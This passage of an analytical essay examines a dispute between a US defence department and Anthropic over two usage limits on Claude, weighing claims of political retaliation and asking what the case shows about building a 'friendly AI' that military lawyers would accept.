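Politics may explain part of the department's reaction. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. If she was right, the department might have accepted the same limits in a quieter negotiation or under a different president. The appeals court rejected the charge of retaliation, so the government's motive remains in dispute. The American military is also divided, since former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief in Anthropic's favour. The case covers one government in one year and provides no evidence about how Chinese or British commanders would have behaved.

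The dispute differed from the question of friendly AI mainly in that nobody was offering a friendly AI. Anthropic itself argued that Claude was too unreliable to trust with autonomous weapons. Both of its limits restricted the people using the model, and neither addressed the goals a highly capable AI might have. A model could have good or dangerous goals with or without the two bans.

The department therefore never had to choose between a fast design and one that specialists had shown to be safe. But its lawyers feared having a supplier's moral judgement built into an AI system, and the maker of a friendly AI would have to persuade them to accept such a system.
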